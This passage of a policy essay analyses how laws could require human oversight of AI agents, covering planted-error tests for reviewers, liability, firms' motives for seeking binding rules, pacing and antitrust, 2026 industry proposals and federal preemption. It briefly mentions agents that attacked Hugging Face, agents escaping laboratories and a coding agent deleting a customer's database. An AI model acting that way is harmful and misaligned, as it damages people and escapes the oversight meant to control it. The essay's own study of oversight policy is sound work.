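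The test must be fairly long to be reliable. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 16, a reviewer who normally catches 90% of errors passes about 96% of the time, but one who catches only 70% still passes about 24% of the time. With 40 errors and a pass mark of 32, the weaker reviewer's chance of passing falls to about 11%. At eight minutes per action, though, the longer test takes two-thirds of a working day.

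Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert when an agent rarely fails. A reviewer who knows that some requests are fake has a reason to read them all. But she may learn to recognise the fakes, and a firm that writes its own test has the same temptation as the teacher in Greenville. Inspectors could write the errors themselves and change them often, but they would need to understand the firm's systems.

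This kind of test also covers only part of oversight. Passi and Singh say that effective overseers need knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the ability to intervene in time. A reviewer may spot every planted error and still have no authority to halt a profitable project. An unannounced drill that measured how long it took to stop an agent after an alarm would test more of these requirements, but it would interrupt real work.

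If a firm is liable for outcomes, it pays for the damage however many reviewers it had, so regulators don't have to measure its oversight. The firm can spend its money on whatever prevents accidents, including careful reading that inspectors can't count. New York State now does something like this for hiring. A law signed in December 2025 lets courts find discrimination from a practice's effects, even if nobody intended it, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer can defend a tool by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would work. New York City's law doesn't require employers to do anything about an audit with bad results.

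Lawsuits are a weak safeguard because they require a victim who knows what happened and a firm that can pay. A rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her last. Suppose an overseer costs $100,000 a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million accident. She prevents an expected $500,000 in harm to society each year, but a firm with only $5 million to lose avoids only $50,000 in expected losses, so it has no financial reason to employ her.

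Liability can also make the other designs less effective. New York employers seem to have withheld their audits partly because a bad result could be used against them in court. A firm whose reviewers stopped only 5% of planted errors would have the same reason to hide the result or avoid running the test. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for what a required audit reveals. A law could make the tests compulsory and keep the results out of court for a limited time while the firm fixes the problem, but people harmed during that time would lose some of the best evidence that the reviewers weren't paying attention.

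## When firms want a binding floor

Firms usually oppose rules that raise their costs, so a company that asks Congress for one invites suspicion. In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey to show how such a request can be sincere. In 1969 an opponent had hit Ted Green of the Boston Bruins with a stick and fractured his skull. Most professionals still played without helmets. One told *Newsweek* that he knew this was foolish but went without because the others did, and that he thought nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

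A helmet slightly narrows a player's view and may make him look timid. If he is the only one wearing a helmet, he may decide that the protection isn't worth the disadvantage, but if everyone wears one, no player gains an advantage. A player can therefore refuse to wear a helmet and still vote for a rule that requires everyone to wear one. In the same way, a vendor that drops human oversight of its AI agents can sincerely ask for a law that requires it of all vendors.

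The National Hockey League began to require helmets in 1979, but only for new players. A few who had signed earlier played without helmets for years, so some players evidently did mind wearing them. A rule also burdens some firms more than others.

### Firms with different costs

In the earlier example, two vendors split a market worth 12, and without a floor both drop oversight and earn 2 each. With a floor, each earns 6 minus its own cost of oversight, so a vendor gains from the floor only if oversight costs it less than 4.

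The table shows what happens when oversight costs vendor A 1 and costs its rival 1, 5 or 7.

| Rival's cost | A's profit without a floor | A's profit with a floor | Rival's profit without a floor | Rival's profit with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 0 (leaves the market) |

A rival with a cost of 5 opposes the floor, since it would earn 1 instead of 2. A rival with a cost of 7 would lose money under the floor, so it closes. Vendor A then serves the whole market and earns 12 − 1 = 11. A gains 9, of which 3 comes from ending the race and 6 from losing its competitor.

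Vendor A supports the floor in all three rows, so its support is weak evidence about its reasons. The northern manufacturers who backed the Fair Labor Standards Act were in a similar position, because most already paid more than the proposed minimum wage.

A firm's position on the floor can also change. If the rival with a cost of 5 bought monitoring software that cut its cost to 3, it would earn 3 with the floor in place and start to support it. A company that has just spent heavily on supervision therefore has a new reason to want its rivals to do the same.

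### Three motives

A vendor may want a floor to escape the race. Vendor A's gain in the first row comes from this escape, and its rival gains as much. But customers and outsiders don't always gain when competitors escape a contest. Sellers would also like to escape a price war, for example, even though customers benefit from the lower prices.

The second motive is to raise rivals' costs. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in 1983 that a firm can profit from an increase in its own costs if its rivals' costs rise more, even if the rivals stay in the market. Suppose oversight prevented no accidents. Without a floor, both vendors would drop it and earn 6 each. If a floor cost vendor A 1 and its rival 3, and the rival raised its prices and lost 2 in sales to A, A would earn 6 + 2 − 1 = 7, so it would want the floor even though it had no safety benefit.

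A firm may also want a binding rule to protect it from blame. Suppose lawsuits over its agents' accidents cost a vendor $3 million a year. If a law required $1 million of oversight a year and treated compliance as a complete defence in court, the vendor would save $2 million a year, even if the oversight prevented no accidents. A rule can also protect managers from investors, who may forgive a delay more easily if the law requires it.

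These motives lead firms to want different things from a law.

| Motive | What the firm would ask for | What it would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping the race | A rule that binds every close competitor, with inspections of its own work too | Exemptions for firms that take its customers |
| Raising rivals' costs | Requirements that cost small firms as much as large ones | Free testing or public money for small firms |
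| Shifting blame | Official approval that counts as a defence in court | Full liability on top of the rule |

The first two motives are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the firm wants its competitors covered. An offer to pay for small firms' compliance would help distinguish them. A firm that only wants to escape the race should welcome the offer, while a firm that wants to burden its rivals should not. Share prices could also help, since investors would seem to expect relief from costly competition if news of a rule raised the shares of every company it covered, and harm to rivals if only the largest company's shares rose. Internal documents would be better evidence, but they usually emerge only in lawsuits.

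Firms sometimes support a mild rule because they fear a harsher one. The vendor whose oversight costs 5 opposes the floor when the alternative is no rule, but it would rather earn 1 under the floor than 0 under a ban. AI developers have reason to fear harsher measures. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. A company that has lost its main product overnight may prefer a statute whose requirements it knows in advance.

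### Restraint without a law

Hockey players didn't need a law because their league could make the rule and bar anyone who broke it from playing, but AI developers have no equivalent body. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. But FINRA works because federal law requires brokers who deal with the public to join, so an AI version would probably need a law too.

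Firms may also hold back on their own if they fear the same disaster, as in the model Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026. Each firm sees the other's progress and can change its speed at any moment, from a pause to full speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it continues during a pause until safety research catches up. Development costs nothing, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls by a smaller amount with its rival's, so both earn more if both advance.

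An example with invented numbers shows when pacing, or advancing only as fast as safety research, is worth more than racing. Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed, so each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both race and 5% if both pace themselves. The firms discount future profits by 15% a year, and only racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. The value of pacing, in years of current profit, is then 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.05) = 10. The value of racing is 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10 + the risk), which is about 14 if the risk is 2%, 10 if it is 5%, and 7 if it is 10%. The firms therefore prefer joint pacing only if the risk is above 5%.

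A shared preference for pacing isn't enough, because one firm might still pull ahead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. The leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety level and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. The leader has to wait because the risk depends only on the most advanced firm, so a follower that slows down doesn't reduce it.

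Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. But even if safety research moved almost as fast as development, racing would remain a possible equilibrium at some levels of risk.

Secrecy undermines pacing more the longer it lasts. Suppose a year of extra full-speed development raises a firm's profit by about 30%, and one firm secretly runs at full speed while its rival moves at half speed. Hiding this for three months gives the firm a six-week lead and about 4% more profit, while hiding it for a year gives it a six-month lead and about 15% more profit.

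Fudenberg and Koh also assume that hidden capabilities create no risk until the firm deploys them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests otherwise, because OpenAI had not yet released the agents that carried it out. A firm that raced in secret might therefore endanger itself sooner than the model predicts, which would discourage some cheating, but its rival would also be in danger without knowing it.

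*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also models what would happen if every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately. In the model, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and publication would also help foreign competitors.

Independent evaluation is a more practical way to make progress visible. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working among their staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. OpenAI made the same commitment. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that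 the laboratories have not given evaluators full access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, and a contract that large may make Accenture hesitate to report its client.

Some promises are much easier to check than others. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with AI, noting that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

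Competition for staff could partly substitute for regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in. But competition for staff could affect oversight even of agents that a developer uses only internally, because employees, unlike customers, can see whether anyone is monitoring those agents.

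These methods do little to prevent ordinary accidents. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because a disaster would end both firms' profits. A coding agent that deletes one customer's database doesn't threaten the rival vendor, so the rival has no reason to slow down.

### Why firms can't simply agree

Competitors who can't rely on each other's restraint could sign a contract, but in the United States the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that breaks it can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, its managers can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

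The vendors' example shows why courts are so suspicious of agreements between competitors. Suppose oversight costs vendor A 1 and vendor B 5. In the race, each earns 2. If both kept their oversight, A would earn 5 and B would earn 1, so A could pay B 2 to keep its oversight and both would end up with 3. But A would do far better by paying B to close, because A alone would earn 11, while the two together would earn only 6 with oversight. Customers would be left with one vendor, which could charge what it liked. Before allowing a payment, a court would have to be sure that it was for keeping oversight and not for closing.

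The Supreme Court has also rejected the argument that an AI laboratory would most want to make, that competition harms safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, and held that anyone who believed so should ask Congress for an exemption. Courts would likewise reject a defense of an agreement to delay new models if it relied on the dangers of racing.

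Antitrust law leaves room for other kinds of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several, including joint safety tests, shared incident reports, pooled computing power, and an agreement to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The pause probably carries the most antitrust risk, since it comes closest to an agreement to restrict output. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models by 2025, so the law evidently doesn't prevent all joint work.

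Felstead argues that fear of an investigation can deter laboratories even when their plans are legal. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. That year, the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been in force since 2000. By November 2026, Seul, Kully and Serafino had published *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, which gives laboratories legal advice on such coordination.

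Felstead proposes legal protection modelled on existing rules for joint research. Under a 1984 law, for example, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture are liable only for actual damages if a court later rules against them. Amodei's September plan went further by including an antitrust waiver that would let laboratories in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, according to The New Indian Express.

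An antitrust waiver would allow firms to agree on a minimum standard but wouldn't require them to. That could be enough in an assurance game, where each firm is willing to maintain human oversight if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm could refuse to join the agreement and take the others' customers, or join and then cheat. A waiver could also protect an agreement that served only the firms, unless it covered only specific safety measures and required the firms to publish the terms.

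Antitrust law is much more lenient towards firms that lobby together for a law. In the 1950s railroads in Pennsylvania ran a publicity campaign for tougher laws on heavy trucks, which were taking their freight. The Supreme Court decided in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that this did not break the Sherman Act, even if the railroads wanted to ruin the truckers. AI companies can therefore campaign together for a limit that would be legally risky to agree on among themselves. This gives firms that want to escape a race a legitimate reason to go to Congress, but it also protects firms that want to burden their rivals.

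### What the companies asked for in 2026

In his first essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. He argued for acting now because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His plan had three steps: the embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and negotiations with authoritarian governments.

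He preferred a law to a voluntary agreement. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he called regulation of all leading US developers the most effective method because it would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The hockey player who wanted the league to decide made the same argument. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he added that companies should also set standards together in the meantime, since laws take time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

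Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia first signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes it as four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. In that paper's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up.

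In the same model, a minimum for safety work would achieve much less than a limit on speed. If every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. If they all followed a common speed limit, it would fall to about 4%. The paper takes the 75% from another group's scenario, so the difference between the two policies is more informative than the absolute risk figures.

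On 30 November several companies spoke out within hours of each other. Amodei's second essay proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of progress overall. Common Dreams reports that the legislation would let the government block models it considered unsafe. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as saying that a legal mandate is the only way to ensure that every company complies.

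OpenAI published its proposals the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, but they also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen report that the plan would require laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British call for a global pact, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen don't list Meta among the companies that called for limits that day, although it had signed the accord. By 2 December Congress had passed no new law.

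David Sacks, the White House adviser who objects to the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. In October he had attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The draft would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, which he warned would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The threshold is about a hundredth of the computing used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), and a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

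### Which motives fit

Anthropic's record is some evidence that it wants to escape a race. It accepted evaluators before any law required them, wants a rule that would bind it along with its rivals, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These choices cost money, but six weeks is a short delay, and the company may have needed the time for its own security.

The suspicion that Anthropic wants to protect its position also has some basis. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei promises in his first essay that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slowed equally, the leader would keep its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, by contrast, the leader waits while its rival catches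 up. A rule that held back only the most advanced models would work more like that equilibrium, and Anthropic's support for such a rule would be good evidence that it is sincere.

The charge that Anthropic wants to raise rivals' costs depends largely on which companies the law would cover. Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting small companies that don't work at the frontier. If Sacks describes the draft correctly, its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is hard to reconcile with that position. A company that only wanted to escape a race wouldn't need to bind firms that use a hundredth of the leaders' computing power, because such firms are rarely close competitors.

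There is also a safety argument for the low threshold, because more efficient training will let small firms build models as dangerous as today's largest. A law could reduce the burden on small firms by paying for their audits, or by charging developers for audits in proportion to revenue. Anthropic's response to such a change would be better evidence of its motives than its essays are.

Blame-shifting is the motive that fits Anthropic least, at least where lawsuits are concerned. Amodei writes in the second essay, in a passage thezvi quotes, that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A firm seeking legal protection would ask for the opposite. The law could still spread blame outside the courts. If the government could block a model and chose not to, the developer could point to that decision after an accident.

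OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. It recently faced the disadvantage of being cautious alone, since its September pause left its rivals free to continue. But the leading developers all have similar reasons to favour limits that apply to everyone and preserve the largest companies' position.

According to The New Indian Express, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. They probably never have, but the laws they do ask for needn't bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, and in the vendors' example the firm that asks for the floor earns more under it. The floor can still be a good idea. If oversight costs every vendor 1, the floor ends a real race and benefits outsiders as well as the firms. Lawmakers can learn more from a rule's effects on accidents,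 prices and small competitors than from who asked for it.

### Whether any of this concerns human oversight

The proposals mostly concern how companies train and test models. Embedded evaluators come closest to a check on human supervision. Amodei wrote that they could see whether a company follows the training, deployment and safeguard practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express. An evaluator could notice that nobody answers alarms at night, but their role would be to report the problem, not to stop the agent.

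In a post that Common Dreams reproduces, Amodei also described his speed limit as a way to make sure that "humans stay in the loop of AI development". A waiting period would give people time to study a new model before it helped to build the next one. OpenAI's proposed limit on capability would keep AI systems at a level people can judge. Altman and Brockman warned that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". But none of these proposals specifies which actions need a person's approval, who may stop an agent, or how many agents one person may watch.

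In the vendors' example, a vendor supports a floor if oversight costs it less than it would lose if both it and its rival dropped their checks. Approval prompts hurt sales because customers dislike them, and most accidents with coding agents harm only the customer who ran the agent. A vendor therefore has little to gain from a law that requires prompts, and Anthropic has advised lawmakers against requiring approval for every action. By contrast, an agent that escapes from a laboratory can lead to new laws and lawsuits that affect the whole industry, while keeping someone on call to stop it costs a few salaries. Developers might well support a law requiring that kind of on-call staff if a legislature proposed one.

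For agents that companies buy and use, the demand for a floor will probably have to come from the people the agents could hurt if unsupervised, much as unions, not employers, sponsored California's SB 947.

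## How a floor becomes a ceiling

A minimum standard can become a maximum in two ways. A higher level of government can write its minimum so that lower governments cannot require more. Firms can also do only what the law requires, even if they did more before, so that hardly anyone exceeds the minimum. Both are serious risks for a floor on human oversight of AI agents, because nobody yet knows how much oversight is enough and lawmakers may well set the first level too low.

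### An airbag and an injection

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Floor preemption displaces only weaker state rules, while ceiling preemption displaces stricter ones as well. Two Supreme Court cases show that it can be hard to tell which kind a safety rule creates.

In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C., and was seriously injured. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda under local law for leaving one out. The federal standard for 1987 models required carmakers to fit airbags or other automatic restraints in only a tenth of their new cars. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled for Honda, five to four. The majority reasoned that the Transportation Department had wanted a gradual introduction and a mix of devices, and that requiring an airbag in every car would have frustrated this plan.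 Under the federal statute, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law", but the majority held that this clause did not protect a lawsuit that conflicted with the standard's purpose.

Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her forearm to gangrene in 2000 after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug and some of it reached an artery. A jury found the warning on the drug's label inadequate, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. In 2006 the FDA had declared that its labelling rules set both a floor and a ceiling. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Levine. Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for FDA permission, so it could have obeyed both federal and state law. The majority gave no weight to the FDA's declaration, since Congress had not barred such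 lawsuits in 70 years.

Honda won because the majority thought officials had deliberately chosen a limited requirement. The same reasoning could apply to AI agents. If Congress required a person to approve deployments and explained that more prompts would tire reviewers, a court might strike down a state rule that also required approval for deletions, even if the federal law never mentioned preemption.

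William Buzbee, a law professor, argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that floors and ceilings are asymmetric because a floor lets states and courts add protection and correct an outdated rule, while a ceiling leaves everything to one federal decision. If the best level of oversight is 6 on a ten-point scale and Congress sets a floor of 4, any state can raise its own requirement to 6. If Congress sets a ceiling of 4, no state can exceed 4 until Congress acts. If Congress picks 8, a floor is the worse mistake, because states can go below a ceiling of 8 but not a floor of 8. A federal minimum that also prohibits stricter state rules prevents states from correcting either mistake.

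### From a moratorium to section 9(b)

Congress has moved from a very broad override of state AI laws to narrower ones. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Executive Order 14365 followed in December 2025. A president can't void a state law by order, so the order relied on the Justice Department's task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The advocacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. *Wyeth* gives courts some reason to be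 sceptical when an agency announces a ceiling that Congress did not enact.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft exempted laws on the use and deployment of models. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, but did not say how this differed from preempting them. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, reported that the draft would leave Illinois's law in place. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor "into a federal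 ceiling".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires the larger developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and accept outside audits. Under section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in these three areas. This provision is aimed at the state laws on advanced models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

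On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaces this clause with "floor preemption". States could keep laws that protect people more than federal law does, and federal law would override only weaker ones.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Expiry of the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | AI laws in general | Ten years |
| Draft bill, June 2026 | Laws on the development of models | Three years |
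| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | None |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws that protect people less than the federal one | None reported |

Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that Trahan had not released the full text of the new version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She may not need his support, since Democrats won both chambers in November. But H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so the wording that matters will probably be in a new bill.

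### What section 9(b) would leave to the states

The July text matters because it is the fullest version on paper, but it barely addresses human oversight. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI model carrying out a major cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". But the nine subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, from cybersecurity to incident response, do not include how people supervise agents.

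States could still regulate companies that use agents. Section 9(c) preserves rules for deployers and users, as well as generally applicable laws, so California could keep its requirement that a person corroborate an automated dismissal. A state could also require companies that use payments agents to keep a trained person on call.

A state might be able to require developers to have someone on call while they test an agent. Section 9(b) doesn't clearly prohibit this, because the rule wouldn't require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. But the state could not make developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks or admit outside inspectors, so it might have no practical way to find out whether anyone was supervising.

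The prohibition also covers more developers than the federal duties do. The duties begin at 10²⁶ operations, while section 9's definition of a developer includes anyone who builds or trains an AI model. A state could not require a smaller developer to report that it had lost control of a model, even though the developer would not have to report this to the federal government. The gap widens as training becomes more efficient, and only Congress could close it, because the Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

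Timing creates another gap. ARI points out that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the federal system of private verification would take years to set up. The bill gives the government 180 days to write licensing rules for verifiers. It gives the largest developers a year to hire a verifier after the government issues the first suitable licence. Even if the government issued that licence on the day the rules came out, a developer could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire a verifier. Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty stand until its federal replacement took effect.

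The word "new" is also unclear. California's law took effect in January 2026, so the state could argue that its obligations are not new. The sponsors' summary suggests they meant obligations beyond the federal ones, but a court would have to decide.

### Who decides what is more protective

Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" under Trahan's outline, a question that doesn't arise under a flat prohibition. Suppose federal law requires developers to report serious accidents within three days, and a state requires them to report accidents and near misses within fifteen. The state's rule covers more events but allows more time. If Congress doesn't specify how to compare the two rules, a developer can sue and ask a judge to decide.

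Three older laws handle the question differently. Federal health privacy rules let states keep laws that are "more stringent" and list what counts, such as giving patients greater access to their own records. Under the Clean Air Act, California decides whether its car emissions rules as a whole are at least as protective as the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency then grants or refuses a waiver. A state that wants to run its own workplace safety programme has to persuade the Labor Department that the programme will be at least as effective as the federal one.

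Comparing a state's rules with the federal floor as a whole package gives states more freedom, because one weaker provision doesn't invalidate the rest, but comparing them provision by provision makes it clearer to firms which rules apply. If a federal department decides, the floor depends on who runs the department. A waiver may not last either. In 2025 Congress voted to cancel three of California's waivers.

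Human oversight rules are especially hard to compare, since requiring more approvals can mean less protection. Suppose federal law requires approval for a few kinds of action that include 80% of the dangerous ones, and a state requires approval for everything. If reviewers refused dangerous actions as often as Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command, fresh reviewers under the federal rule would stop about 14% of dangerous actions (80% of 17%), while tired reviewers under the state rule would stop only 5%. A judge who compared the rules by the number of approvals they require would wrongly conclude that the state's is more protective.

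A better test would be based on what overseers can do. A law could define a state rule as more protective if it gives overseers more time per decision, more authority to stop an agent or more information about it, without reducing the others. Some rules would fail this test because they improve one of these at the expense of another, and someone would still have to judge whether those rules are more protective overall.

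### One rulebook or fifty

Companies that operate nationwide have good reasons to want a single rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, described the worst case at a debate on 1 December, in which some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Agents could face the same problem if one state required companies to keep complete logs of an agent's actions for a year and another required them to delete customers' data after 30 days. A floor wouldn't resolve this conflict, because each rule is more protective in a different way.

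Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office for replacing "a fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards.

The industry's estimate of the savings is weaker than these arguments. CCIA's chief economist calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted only 131.

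Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, accepted at the same debate that federal law could bring consistency. He argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption, under which a state rule gives way if a company can't obey both it and the federal rule. This would preserve more protection, but settling conflicts this way is slow. Geier's case took eight years from the crash to the final ruling, and Levine's took nine from the injection. Conflict preemption also doesn't settle conflicts between two states' laws.

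One argument against a single rulebook is that it becomes outdated. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own AI bill failed in 2026, said of a three-year bar on state rules, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Congress has not raised the federal minimum wage since 2009, and there is little reason to expect it to update AI rules more reliably. A single rulebook also stops states from trying stricter rules and showing their effects. New York and Illinois went beyond California's law on advanced models within months, and a clause like section 9(b) would have prevented that.

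Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states also warned Congress that if it barred state laws, the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the bar in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. They were writing about the June draft, but *Geier* suggests that a clause preserving state law would not end such lawsuits.

According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association has proposed that the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope, while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate. This division works fairly well for agents. An agent that escapes from a laboratory can do damage anywhere, so a federal rule makes sense, while a state can supervise a local hospital that uses an agent to schedule patients.

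The argument for one rulebook is also weaker for supervision than for model design, where contradictory rules would be a serious problem. Staffing rules rarely contradict each other. If one state requires an overseer for every ten agents and another requires one for every twenty, a company can obey both by hiring one for every ten.

### Europe's limits on its members

The EU's AI Act is closer to a ceiling than a floor. According to its first recital, the act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the act itself authorises them to. France therefore probably could not require developers of high-risk systems to add an approval step that the act doesn't mention, because this would keep out products that companies may sell elsewhere in the EU.

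Article 2(11) makes an exception that lets member states adopt laws "more favourable to workers" when employers use AI, and allow collective agreements that give workers stronger protection. France could require a trained manager to review every dismissal that software recommends, and a German union could negotiate a limit on how many agents one employee has to watch. The act also lets governments restrict remote biometric identification more tightly than it does.

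The exception protects the people an employer uses AI on, but not a customer whose records an agent deletes. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the Commission's draft might stop countries from regulating even AI systems for which it set hardly any requirements. If this is also true of the final act, countries could be barred from setting their own rules for an ordinary coding agent, even though the act itself requires hardly anything of it. The duties for high-risk systems have also been postponed. Until they apply, the act doesn't require human oversight of those systems, and a government that required it to protect customers could face a legal challenge.

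### Firms that settle at the minimum

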